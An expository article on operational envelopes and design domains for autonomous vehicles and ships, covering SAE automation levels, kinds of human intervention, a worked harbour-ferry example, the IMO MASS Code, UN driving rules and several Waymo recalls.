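# Human intervention when an autonomous system leaves its operational envelope

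## Autonomous operation under stated conditions

Engineers call a car, ship or aircraft autonomous when it can carry out a task without human help under conditions its designers set beforehand. For example, a driverless metro train runs on a sealed track, and a self-driving car may use a motorway only in fair weather and slow traffic. A system's operational envelope is the set of capabilities and limits within which its makers intend the whole system to operate. A vehicle will eventually leave its envelope, perhaps because fog comes down, a sensor breaks or a road crew moves the lanes, and a person or software must then decide what it does next.

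*Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy more narrowly than the everyday sense of self-government. A process on a ship has autonomy if, under certain conditions, automation controls it "without human assistance", and if it was designed and verified to run that way. ISO advises writers not to use the term without stating which processes, what period or what conditions they mean. On that view, "This ship is autonomous" is incomplete. A complete claim would be "This ship can navigate by itself in open water, in daylight, with waves under two metres", which a surveyor could check.

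An automatic process, like an autonomous one, can run without human control under specified conditions. The two differ in whether a person still has to stand by. An autopilot that holds a heading is automatic. The steering becomes autonomous, in ISO's sense, once someone has designed it to work with no helmsman present and verified that it does.

The engineering association SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" in J3016, its reference document on automated driving (*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021). SAE argues that even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users, and that the word obscures how far a vehicle depends on outside sources for its data. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) keep the word for ships in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*. They argue that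 people already use it, so a clear definition will do more good than a campaign against it. They also reject stronger definitions that require learning or perception, because these leave no clear line between an adaptive controller with sensors and "real" autonomy.

The disagreement is mostly about a label, since both sides make the system's autonomy depend on stated conditions. Rødseth and colleagues point out that "under certain conditions" implies that the system must return to human control when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a ship's bridge may be unattended on a calm night and fully crewed in port.

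### From the flight envelope to roads and ships

Aircraft designers defined limits of this kind long before cars were automated. *Flight Envelope* (2025), an article in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, defines the flight envelope as the capabilities of a design in terms of airspeed and load factor or altitude. Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in steady level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. *Airplane Performance Envelopes*, a university textbook chapter, uses the term "operational flight envelope" for the area enclosed by the limits of normal operation on a chart of altitude against airspeed. A pilot who dives past a published speed limit is flying "outside the envelope".

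The limits depend on one another. The speed at which a wing stalls rises with the square root of the load factor, so an aeroplane that stalls at 60 knots in level flight will stall at 120 knots if the pilot pulls up hard enough to reach a load factor of 4. If the airframe can bear a load factor of no more than 4, the pilot can overstress the aircraft before stalling it at speeds above 120 knots. Engineers plot these boundaries on a chart of airspeed against load factor, called the V–n diagram, and verify the structure with ground and flight tests. *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a chapter from the same textbook, points out that a vertical gust can load an aeroplane as heavily as a manoeuvre, or more heavily, so the aircraft can reach its limits without any action by the pilot.

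Automated driving has a similar device, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of specific conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, for which engineers design one automated function. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. All of the conditions have to hold at once, so an empty road does not make up for darkness if the ODD requires daylight. The first version of J3016 used the term "driving modes", which SAE International replaced because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

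The idea changed when it moved from aircraft to road vehicles. A flight envelope describes what an airframe can do and withstand, traditionally with a pilot making the judgments, whereas an ODD describes the conditions in which software can make them. Those conditions are also harder to check. An airspeed indicator shows airspeed, but no single instrument shows that a road has good lane markings and no construction work, two of the conditions in another of SAE International's examples.

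ISO acknowledges that the car industry's ODD inspired its equivalent for ships, but calls the ship version an "operational envelope" because it also covers operation under human control. The envelope must specify which tasks belong to people and which to automation. According to Rødseth and colleagues, shipping expects to keep people involved because a large ship costs far more than a car and can do far more damage, which makes a staffed control centre ashore worth paying for. Most merchant ships also move slowly and have room around them, which gives an operator time to understand a situation and step in.

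The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not binding. IMO expects a mandatory version in 2032.

A claim of autonomy includes the conditions under which the system operates, so a high degree of automation can be easy or hard to reach depending on how narrow those conditions are. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, compares the degree of automation with the openness of the surroundings, because a system meets more uncertainty and more unexpected situations in more open surroundings. Metros run in closed surroundings, where isolated track and protected platforms prevent most unexpected situations. *Improving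 Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, cites a 2013 count of 48 metro lines in 32 cities that ran with no staff aboard.

Singapore introduced driverless trains in 2003, but in 2018 it put staff back on most of them to improve reliability. When an unstaffed train broke down, a driver had to travel to it, whereas a driver on board could assess the fault immediately.

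### Who must act when the conditions fail

SAE International's scale, the best-known classification of automated cars, has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could). The levels describe features rather than vehicles, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature for parking. The relevant levels here are 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must act when the conditions fail.

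At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some objects and events. The driver has to watch constantly for the rest and take over as soon as it becomes necessary, whether or not a warning sounds.

At Level 3, the driver takes over at the system's request. Within its ODD, the system does all of the driving, including watching the road. It also checks whether it is about to leave the ODD. If so, it issues what SAE International calls a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise the system before the request, but must be able to notice the request and respond. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings without having monitored it beforehand.

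If a Level 4 system is about to leave its ODD, or if something breaks, the system itself must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked on the hard shoulder. The person inside is a passenger and may be asleep. A Level 4 car may still sound an alert as the motorway ends, which makes it look like Level 3 from the driver's seat, but it will park itself if the passenger sleeps through the alert. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes the two levels by why you will need to drive if prompted: "in order to maintain safety" at Level 3, and "in order to reach your destination" at Level 4.

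The manufacturer assigns a driving automation level to state what the design intends, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The level defines whose job it is to act, but doesn't establish whether that person is able to. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep but is still, by definition, the "fallback-ready user".

### In, on and out of the loop

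A second set of terms, such as "in the loop", describes the person's position instead of the machine's. People use these terms loosely, so it helps to define them. The loop is the control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that keeps a vehicle on course.

A person is in the loop if the operation depends on that person acting or approving. An operator who berths an otherwise highly automated cargo ship is in the loop, because the ship does not berth without the operator. A person is on the loop if the automation runs by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Hoem and colleagues describe trials of small self-driving shuttle buses in Norway, where an attendant on each bus monitored it and could take over if necessary. A person who does neither is out of the loop, like the sleeping passenger in the Level 4 car.

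The Level 3 driver fits none of these positions for a whole journey. This driver is better described as out of the loop until the takeover request arrives, and then obliged to be in the loop within seconds. Hoem and colleagues' simplified table of the SAE levels puts the Level 3 driver on the loop, monitoring all the time, but J3016 does not require the Level 3 user to supervise.

### Approving, taking over and aborting

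"Human intervention" can mean at least three different acts, and much of the confusion about oversight comes from failing to distinguish them. J3016 contains a clear example of each.

A driverless car stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote operator looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. This is approval, because the operator decides only whether the car can proceed, and the car does all of the driving.

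A Level 3 car in a motorway traffic jam reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a request to intervene. The driver takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage. In a takeover like this, the driver assumes control of the vehicle and does everything that driving involves.

An abort ends an operation before it is complete because continuing is more dangerous than stopping. For example, a driver stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver lets go of the button and the car stops.

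Approving, taking over and aborting require very different amounts of understanding and skill. To approve, the person has to understand one object or one proposed move, usually while the vehicle is stationary. To take over, the person has to understand the whole situation, including the vehicle's speed, its position and what the traffic behind is doing, and be able to keep driving for as long as necessary. Aborting can require much less. The driver with the key fob only has to see that the car should not keep moving, and doesn't have to work out a way round the dog. This assumes that stopping is possible and safer than going on, which is often true of a car in a car park but not always true elsewhere. Rødseth and colleagues observe that it may be impossible to define any fully safe condition for a ship at sea with a stopped engine.

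They also differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Without approval, the car in front of the bag stays where it is, perhaps blocking the lane. With the key fob, letting go stops the car, so a driver who drops the fob aborts the manoeuvre. An unanswered takeover request is the dangerous case, because the car is still moving towards something its software cannot handle. As a last resort, some cars then stop automatically in their current path of travel.

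SAE International strongly discourages speaking loosely about who "has control", because the word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. In casual speech, a remote assistant who tells a car it can proceed because the object ahead is an empty bag is "in control", although the assistant never drives the car. The same is said of a driver who uses a key fob to make a car park itself, even though the driver does not steer.

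A single incident can call for more than one of these acts. Rødseth and colleagues sketch a design in which a ship navigates by itself until the traffic becomes too dense. The software then sends a request to an operator ashore and keeps the ship under way while it waits. If the operator does not take control in time, the software follows a rule that a designer wrote months or years earlier and aborts, for instance by stopping the ship and holding its position. Under the new international code, the ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, according to IMO.

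Standards, codes and manufacturers' manuals assign someone to decide what happens when an autonomous system's stated conditions no longer hold. Whether that person can do so depends on what the software can detect, what the person can see, and how many seconds are left to act.

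## How an operational envelope is specified

An operational envelope has to be written down before anyone can say that a ship or car has left it. Writing the specification usually starts with listing what could go wrong and ends with testing at the envelope's limits.

A hypothetical uncrewed passenger ferry crosses a harbour 1,500 metres wide at 5 metres per second (m/s), or about 10 knots, so a crossing takes five minutes. An operator follows each trip from a control room ashore. The ferry may sail only when the wind is no stronger than 12 m/s, the waves are no higher than 1 metre, visibility is at least 1,000 metres and no more than five other vessels are nearby.

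### From hazards to limits

Before setting those four numbers, the designers carry out a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the ferry could hurt people and the conditions that make each one more likely. Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, the limits on each automated function also come from a risk assessment. Designers should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, such as a lightning strike that disables the ferry's radar and radio link.

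The next step is to turn the dangerous conditions into attributes, each of which an instrument or a program can measure. "Bad weather" is not an attribute, because two people could disagree about whether it has arrived. Wind speed is one. The ferry's limits come from four hazards:

| Hazard | Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The wind pushes the ferry into the quay as it berths | Wind speed | At most 12 m/s |
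| The gangway jumps and a passenger falls | Wave height | At most 1 m |
| The ferry detects an approaching boat too late | Visibility | At least 1,000 m |
| The ferry turns away from one boat and into another | Other vessels within 1,000 m | At most 5 |

Even wind speed needs a fuller definition than this. A ten-minute average of 12 m/s can include gusts of 16 m/s or more, and the ferry's wind limit applies to gusts because they push it into the quay. Oceanographers usually give wave height as the average of the highest third of the waves, so a sea with a stated wave height of one metre will occasionally produce a wave close to two metres high. The specification has to state what each instrument measures, where it is placed and how long it averages its readings.

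To set a threshold, the designers work out how bad a condition can get before the ferry runs out of time, thrust or some other margin. The fastest boats in the harbour travel at 10 m/s, so one coming head-on closes on the ferry at 15 m/s and covers 1,000 metres in 67 seconds. Suppose simulations show that the ferry needs 40 seconds to confirm what it has detected and get clear, plus 8 seconds for each vessel nearby, because each one leaves it less room to turn. The designers assume three vessels nearby, because small boats tend to stay in port in fog. The ferry then needs 64 seconds, so visibility of 1,000 metres is just enough.

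### Limits that are safe singly and unsafe together

The designers took the limit of five vessels from other simulations, run in clear weather. With five vessels nearby the ferry needs 80 seconds, and it has 200 when visibility is 3,000 metres. At the visibility limit it has only 67 seconds, which is enough in light traffic but not with five vessels nearby. The ferry can therefore be in danger on a busy, foggy afternoon even though every reading is within its limit.

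Wind and waves combine in another way, by using up the same thrust. Say that a 12 m/s wind takes 70% of the sideways thrust the ferry has at the quay, and that one-metre waves take 50%. Together they demand 120%. The force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, and the steady push of the waves grows roughly with the square of their height, so the designers can write a joint limit:

70 × (wind speed ÷ 12)² + 50 × (wave height)² ≤ 100

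This allows wind of up to 10.1 m/s in one-metre waves, or waves of up to 0.77 metres in a 12 m/s wind. Flight envelopes have curved edges for a similar reason.

The designers could avoid the formula by lowering the wind limit to 10 m/s in all conditions. The thrusters could then handle any permitted mix of wind and waves, and an operator could check the limits at a glance. But the ferry would stay in port on days with flat water and an 11 m/s wind. A joint limit lets the ferry sail on those days, but it is harder to explain and takes more testing.

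WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from an engineering department at the University of Warwick, concerns the guidance that United Nations negotiators are drafting for automated cars. It would have the guidance recognise dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. The change is small but useful, because testers can choose conditions to test more easily if they know, for example, that heavy rain is a problem above 80 km/h than if they know only that rain and speed are linked.

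### Testing at the edges

Tests have to show that the ferry is safe up to its limits and what it does just beyond them, since the wind can exceed the 12 m/s limit. IMO asks the applicant to submit a test plan to the flag state, the country that registers the ship, before testing begins. The plan should consider the riskiest functions, the boundary conditions, wrong or unexpected inputs, and the system's reaction to faults.

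The number of possible tests grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Testing every combination of the ferry's four attributes at three settings each (well inside the limit, at the limit and just past it) takes 81 tests. With 20 attributes, it would take about 3.5 billion. Designers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, using the hazard analysis as a guide. Points along the two joint limits deserve more attention than a calm day with an empty harbour.

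Testers can't produce a 12 m/s wind and 0.77-metre waves in the harbour on demand, so they do much of the testing in simulators. The IMO recommends simulations or model tests before the first full-scale trial, but says that simulation should not replace full-scale testing. A flag state can issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship begin operating during the trials, for a set period and in a set area.

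When a test fails, the designers return to an earlier step. If the ferry scrapes the quay in an 11 m/s wind, they have to improve the ferry or lower the wind limit. They also have to ask why the hazard analysis missed the problem, because whatever they overlooked may affect other limits too.

### A common vocabulary for roads

A car on public roads needs far more attributes than a harbour ferry, and if every manufacturer chose its own, regulators could not compare one claim with another. BSI, the British standards body, published a common list in 2020 under the name PAS 1883. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, is the international standard that followed. Both arrange conditions as a tree with three main branches:

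- Scenery is whatever stays in place during a drive, such as the type of road, its surface, junctions, tunnels and roadworks.
- Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, and whether the car has a data connection and satellite positioning.
- Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own motion, such as its speed.

Each branch divides into narrower attributes until they can be measured. Weather, for example, includes rainfall, which is measured in millimetres per hour. ISO aims the standard mainly at Levels 3 and 4.

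ISO also specifies a format for the definition, which people and machines should both be able to read. A manufacturer might include motorways, exclude tunnels, and allow rain only if the car stays below 80 km/h.

OpenODD, a project of the standards association ASAM, is meant to give programs exact rules for interpreting such a definition. It is a formal language in which each attribute has a data type and a unit, and each condition has one logical meaning. A program can then check whether a set of readings falls inside or outside the ODD. It can also check whether one ODD contains another, or find parts of an ODD that no scenario in a test library covers. Manufacturers can add attributes that the standard tree lacks.

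A machine check also needs a rule for conditions that the definition doesn't mention. If it doesn't mention snow, for example, a permissive reading puts snow inside the ODD because the manufacturer hasn't excluded it, while a restrictive reading puts it outside because the manufacturer hasn't included it. The restrictive reading is safer, but it can rule out only conditions that the vocabulary has a term for.

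A more basic objection to these taxonomies is that they describe only the environment, while an ODD also depends on what a particular system can do. If two cars are on the same wet motorway at dusk, every road, weather and traffic attribute has the same value for both. But if one car has radar and can follow the vehicle ahead through the spray, while the other relies on cameras and can't, the conditions are inside the first car's ODD and outside the second's.

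The objection applies to the choice of attributes as well as to the thresholds. A particular camera might misread lane markings when the sun is low and straight ahead. This problem depends on the camera and the car's heading, so people who compiled a taxonomy by thinking about roads may not have included an attribute for it.

The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) from HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering firm, pairs the ODD with a "minimum equipment list" of the subsystems that must be free of faults. One vehicle may have several such pairs, so that it can keep operating with reduced capability after a fault or in bad weather. The ferry might need visibility of 1,000 metres with its radar working and 3,000 metres without it. Rødseth and colleagues similarly argue that losing a sensor changes what a ship can do so much that its technical condition must be part of what the authorities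 approve.

A manufacturer specifying an operational design domain needs to supplement the standard form with a description of the system and any attributes that matter only to that system. The form is still useful because a regulator comparing two cars needs to measure both on the same attributes.

### The envelope as a set

The attributes of a system define a mathematical space. Every situation is a point in that space, with one coordinate for each attribute, and an ODD is a subset of the points. Write *w* for wind speed, *h* for wave height, *v* for visibility and *n* for the number of nearby vessels. The ferry's four separate limits then describe the set

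D = {(w, h, v, n) : w ≤ 12, h ≤ 1, v ≥ 1,000, n ≤ 5}

Separate limits always produce a set shaped like a box, and joint limits cut off its dangerous corners. The ferry is safe only at those points of D where two further conditions hold:

70(w/12)² + 50h² ≤ 100 and 40 + 8n ≤ v/15

These sets contain conditions and nothing about people. Rødseth and colleagues define an envelope that also records who does what. They begin with use cases, such as transit in sheltered water or berthing, each of which covers a range of conditions. If Uᵢ is the set of conditions for use case *i*, the conditions of the whole envelope, O, are the union of these sets:

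O = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₘ

They then divide O into pieces for each function of the ship, such as navigation or cargo handling. In each piece, the function is assigned to software, people or both, or is inactive. The pieces must cover all of O without overlapping, so that no situation leaves the function unassigned or gives it conflicting assignments.

On the ferry, software might handle berthing in wind below 8 m/s and the operator ashore might handle it from 8 to 12 m/s. If the designers instead wrote "below 8" and "above 8", nobody would be responsible for berthing at exactly 8 m/s. If they wrote "up to 8" and "from 8", the software and the operator would both be responsible, and might steer against each other.

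Rødseth and colleagues' formula for the no-overlap condition is looser than their explanation of it. If Mⱼₖ is the *k*th piece of function *j*, the formula requires only that the intersection of all the pieces be empty. No situation can then lie in every piece, but two pieces out of three could still overlap. In their explanation, the pieces must be separate from each other, so the formula should require Mⱼₖ ∩ Mⱼₗ = ∅ whenever k ≠ l.

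The aim of the formalism is to let a ship keep its approval when it moves. Rødseth and colleagues reviewed six sets of approval guidelines, from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five ship classification societies, and found that all but one required the application to state a geographical area. A ship that changed its route or its operator might have to repeat much of the process. They propose that a new route should need no fresh approval if each of its use cases is a subset of a use case that the authorities have already approved. With O₁ for the approved envelope and O₂ for the new one, the rule is:

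if for every *j* there is an *i* such that U₂ⱼ ⊆ U₁ᵢ, then O₂ ⊆ O₁

One example voyage, between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway, consists of ten legs and port operations, and the return trip adds another ten. These twenty operations reduce to six use cases and, for three sample functions, eight assignments to software or people. A later voyage that fits within the six use cases could rely on the existing approval, and the applicant could prove the fit by comparing attribute ranges. For instance, a new ferry route meets the traffic requirement if it never has more than four vessels nearby.

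The rule is stricter than necessary in one respect. Suppose the authorities have approved the ferry for a quiet crossing with up to two vessels nearby and a busy crossing with three to five. A new route that may have anything from zero to five vessels is a subset of neither use case, although every situation on it lies inside the approved envelope. The applicant would have to split the route into a quiet case and a busy one.

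The rule is too lenient in a more important respect, because it compares only the attributes on the list. If the new route crosses the mouth of a river and nobody listed current as an attribute, the route will pass and the ferry may be swept off course. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposed passage of the UN guidance for cars that deals with a similar problem. Under that passage, a new area within the existing bounds of an ODD might need no change to the ODD. But if traffic laws or behaviour there differ from those the manufacturer has shown its system can handle, the manufacturer must amend its safety case (the structured argument and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough).

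### Domain and envelope at sea

In the MASS Code, IMO makes the ODDs of individual functions, such as automatic berthing, part of the operational envelope of the whole ship.

The operational envelope should cover the ship's functions and uses, its area of operation (including radio coverage and traffic), its environmental limits, and any limits that change with the mode of operation during a voyage. It should also state how tasks are divided between people and systems. For each function, the design documents should give the conditions in which it works safely, its foreseeable malfunctions, how much humans are involved, and what must be in place before anyone activates it.

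A function can leave its operational design domain (ODD) while the ship stays within its envelope. One ferry's automatic berthing has an ODD that ends at a wind speed of 8 m/s, while the ferry's limit is 12 m/s. In a 9 m/s wind, the software may no longer berth the ferry, but the operator ashore may. IMO calls this a degraded state.

The envelope includes people, so it can change even if a ship's hull, sensors and software stay the same, for example if the company asks one operator to look after two ferries. In a similar example from IMO, adding a second ship to a remote control centre approved for one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval. The applicant also has to summarise who does which task in normal, abnormal and emergency operation, so that the authorities can judge the operators' workload.

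The IMO's definition of an ODD is broader than the usual one for cars because it includes internal events, such as the failure or degradation of a component, along with geography and weather. This partly addresses the objection that an ODD belongs to one system, since a broken radar can put a function outside its ODD even in clear weather.

Rødseth and colleagues wanted an envelope that describes kinds of water, such as a sheltered fairway with light traffic, so that a ship could keep its approval when it moved to similar waters. IMO instead includes the area of operation itself in the envelope. Moving to another harbour can therefore change the envelope even if the new harbour is no more difficult, and the applicant should then repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The flag state may decide how much reassessment is needed, so it could apply something like the subset rule.

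The Code's template suggests wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, current and time of day as possible attributes, but the Code does not set limits for them. Its sample traffic limit is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and the applicant must propose and justify a value for X. The Code applies to cargo ships, not passenger ferries, but the ferry's four limits would fit the template easily.

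### What the UN driving rules require

WP.29, the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts under separate treaties, a Global Technical Regulation that each participating country can work into its own law and a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft UN Regulation on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

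According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. They must show this for the conditions they have chosen, so the ODD largely determines how much they have to prove.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January 2026 draft of the Global Technical Regulation, sets out what a manufacturer has to describe:

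- the geographical limits of the ODD
- the roads, including their type, condition and speed limits
- the environment, including weather and lighting
- the other road users and the traffic.

Apart from the geographical limits, these headings closely match ISO's three branches. The draft did not set numerical performance requirements or prescribe any technology. A manufacturer could exclude rain from the envelope, or include it and provide evidence that the car can drive in it.

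The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade body for the US car industry, saw no need for more detail on operational design domains (ODDs) than ISO 34503 already contains. It told the US road safety regulator that manufacturers have a strong incentive to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD leaves them with more to validate. That argument is good if regulators insist on evidence for the whole ODD. But the Alliance complained that the draft gave no guidance on how many test scenarios are sufficient. Without that guidance, a manufacturer could claim a wide ODD on little evidence and would have only a weak incentive to be precise.

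The Alliance also found the draft unclear about what happens when a manufacturer changes the ODD after certification. It wanted a process that would not require full recertification for small adjustments. Guidance on interpreting the rules is in preparation and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

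### Conditions missing from the list

The ferry can be well within all four of its limits and still be unsafe to operate. For example, it may be about to leave the quay in a 3 m/s wind, on flat water, with 10 kilometres of visibility and no other vessels within 1,000 metres, while sixty people are swimming across its path in a race that has just started from the beach next door.

No change to the thresholds could exclude the race without also keeping the ferry in port on ordinary quiet afternoons, when conditions are best, because both situations produce exactly the same four readings. More generally, if two situations have identical values on every listed attribute, and one is safe and the other is not, no definition that uses only those attributes can separate them.

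The designers can add an attribute, such as people in the water, but that covers only the race, not floating timber or a new steel bridge that sends false echoes to the ferry's radar. They could keep adding attributes without ever knowing whether the list was complete. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to ensure that an envelope is complete, and expect a standard, structured method to help significantly. Such a method would probably help designers find forgotten members of familiar categories, since a team that works through "other users of the harbour" may well think of swimmers, but it would help much less with a category that nobody has thought of.

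The official lists are also open-ended. The last item on IMO's list of what an envelope should contain is any other factors that significantly affect the ship's operations. Including this item is sensible, but a surveyor can't check that a ship complies with it, because designers learn which factors are significant partly by operating the ship.

In another proposal for the UN guidance, WMG pointed out that the ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. A car that is safe in a city where drivers keep to their lanes might not be safe in one where they routinely squeeze between lanes, even if both cities have the same roads, weather and traffic density.

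Regulators mainly respond by treating the list as provisional. Under the draft that Sidley analysed, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards. This will improve the list over time, but somebody has to encounter each missing condition first, and that encounter may end in a crash instead of a near miss.

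A single extra condition, "nothing unusual in the water", would cover the swimmers, the timber and whatever else the ferry's designers had failed to imagine. No instrument measures unusualness, so the ferry's own software would have to recognise when something was unusual, including things the designers had never thought to show it.

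## What counts as being outside the envelope

An autonomous system leaves its envelope when the actual conditions, or its own state, stop meeting the stated limits. A ferry in a 15 m/s wind has left its envelope because the wind exceeds one of its written limits. Swimmers across the ferry's path are a worse problem, but they don't put it outside its envelope because it is still within those limits. The definition matters because alarms, takeover requests and automatic stops usually begin when software or a person notices that a limit is no longer met.

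### Five ways to be outside

Leaving the envelope is easiest to manage when the system can foresee it. Suppose a car's automation works only on motorways, and its map shows that the motorway ends in two kilometres. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car has 67 seconds to hand over to a driver or find somewhere to stop. If it reaches the end without doing either, the fault lies in its planning.

Fog can put a self-driving car outside its operational envelope without warning. Suppose the car's operational design domain requires 200 metres of visibility, and it drives into a fog bank where it can see only 50. Braking from 30 m/s at 5 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop, which is further than it can see. A designer can make the car slow down when fog is likely, but its emergency behaviour must still work in conditions that its normal driving doesn't cover.

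A system can also leave its envelope when one of its own parts fails, such as when a stone breaks a vehicle's radar, even if the road and weather stay the same. A remotely operated ship can leave its envelope when the radio link drops, because the operator ashore can no longer intervene. The IMO wants a ship that loses communication after a security incident to enter a suitable fallback state and stay in it until secure contact returns.

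The fourth case is a condition that the specification doesn't mention. On 6 November 2026, California police were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock when a driverless Waymo taxi tried to overtake them. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the operational design domain (ODD) that California approved. It covers roads, speeds, weather, hours and geography, but not rolling roadblocks. Whether the car was inside its ODD depends on whether the document permits conditions it doesn't mention, which no sensor reading could have settled.

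In the fifth case, a user switches the system on somewhere its makers did not intend it to work. The system does not leave its envelope, because it was never inside. Conditions may be steady and every sensor healthy, so a monitor that looks for change will not detect the mistake, which needs to be caught at activation.

### Failing inside the envelope

None of these five cases covers what happened in 2025, when some of Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that were flashing their red lights. American drivers have to stop for these buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the sensors that detect pedestrians and other road users kept working fully as the cars went by, and no collisions resulted. Stopped school buses are an ordinary part of city driving, so the cars made this mistake in a place and in conditions that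 Waymo meant them to handle.

Let D be the set of situations that meet the written limits, and S the set that the system really does handle safely. An exit takes the system out of D. A failure inside the envelope happens at a point that is in D but not in S. Engineers try to write D so that it fits within S, but they know S only from the situations they have tested. (A ferry that stays in port in a 13 m/s wind it could have managed is at a point in S but not in D, which costs money and hurts nobody.)

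The usual responses to an exit are to warn someone, hand over control or stop. Each needs a trigger, but when a system fails inside D, the obvious one is missing because every limit still holds. The passenger or operator may get no cue. The manufacturer can then fix the problem either by improving the system, which enlarges S, or by tightening the limits, which shrinks D until it excludes the conditions where the system fails.

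Waymo chose to improve its software for school buses, but the update may not have worked. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the regulator began asking in November 2026 whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations came after Waymo had deployed it.

Waymo first responded to the risk of floods by tightening its cars' operating limits. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded fast road, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. This made the cars less likely to meet floodwater but did not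 improve their ability to judge it. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

### From normal operation to contingency plan

For ships, the MASS Code puts several steps between normal operation and an accident. For example, a small uncrewed cargo ship might have an envelope that requires visibility of 1,000 metres when its radar is working and 3,000 metres when it isn't. The ship is in normal operation while it meets the visibility requirement and the rest of its envelope.

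For example, an autonomous ship might lose its radar when visibility is 5 kilometres. The ship is then in a degraded state, which IMO defines as a deviation that could lead to a fallback state, but it can carry on. If fog then cuts visibility to 2 kilometres, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and enters a fallback state that its designers chose in advance, such as holding position clear of the shipping channel. The ship should be able to notify its operators when it enters the fallback state, which should not itself create an intolerable risk. If the risk assessment requires it, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time.

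Now a thruster fails and the ship drifts towards the channel. It is outside its envelope and has also lost its fallback, so it is in what the Code calls an unsafe state, one that could directly cause an accident. The contingency plan now applies, and the operator might call a tug and warn nearby vessels.

The degraded state exists because a ship is a collection of functions, and more than one agent may be able to perform each of them. Write Aⱼ for the conditions in which software can perform function *j*, and Bⱼ for those in which the operator can. Provided that the ship's other limits hold, conditions *x* are inside the envelope if

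*x* ∈ Aⱼ ∪ Bⱼ for every function *j*

A ferry whose software can berth it only in winds up to 8 m/s is still inside its envelope at 9 m/s, as long as the operator is free to take over the berthing. If the operator is busy with a second ferry, the first has no backup for the moment, and the same wind takes it out of its envelope. A degraded state uses up a backup, so the next problem matters more. IMO includes degraded states in the normal operation that a company must consider when deciding how many people it needs.

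The Code does not use these terms entirely consistently. Its chapter on system design applies the term "fallback state" to a ship that keeps operating at a reduced level after a failure, but under the Code's own definitions that ship may only be degraded. The definition of an unsafe state also includes "exceeding capabilities" in a way that could cause an accident, which could be read to cover a ship that is within every written limit but about to hit something. That reading would be useful, but the Code's remedies don't fit it, because the fallback state and the contingency plan both start only when the ship deviates from the envelope.

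A driverless taxi has fewer steps available because a single function does all of the driving and nobody on board is expected to take over. Once that function is outside its operational design domain (ODD), the car generally has to go straight to its fallback.

### The draft UN guidance for cars

The guidance that will accompany the UN driving rules has a passage on operation outside the operational design domain (ODD). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the negotiators compromised on changes to its wording. They replaced "the ADS" (the automated driving system) with "an ADS feature", and "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions".

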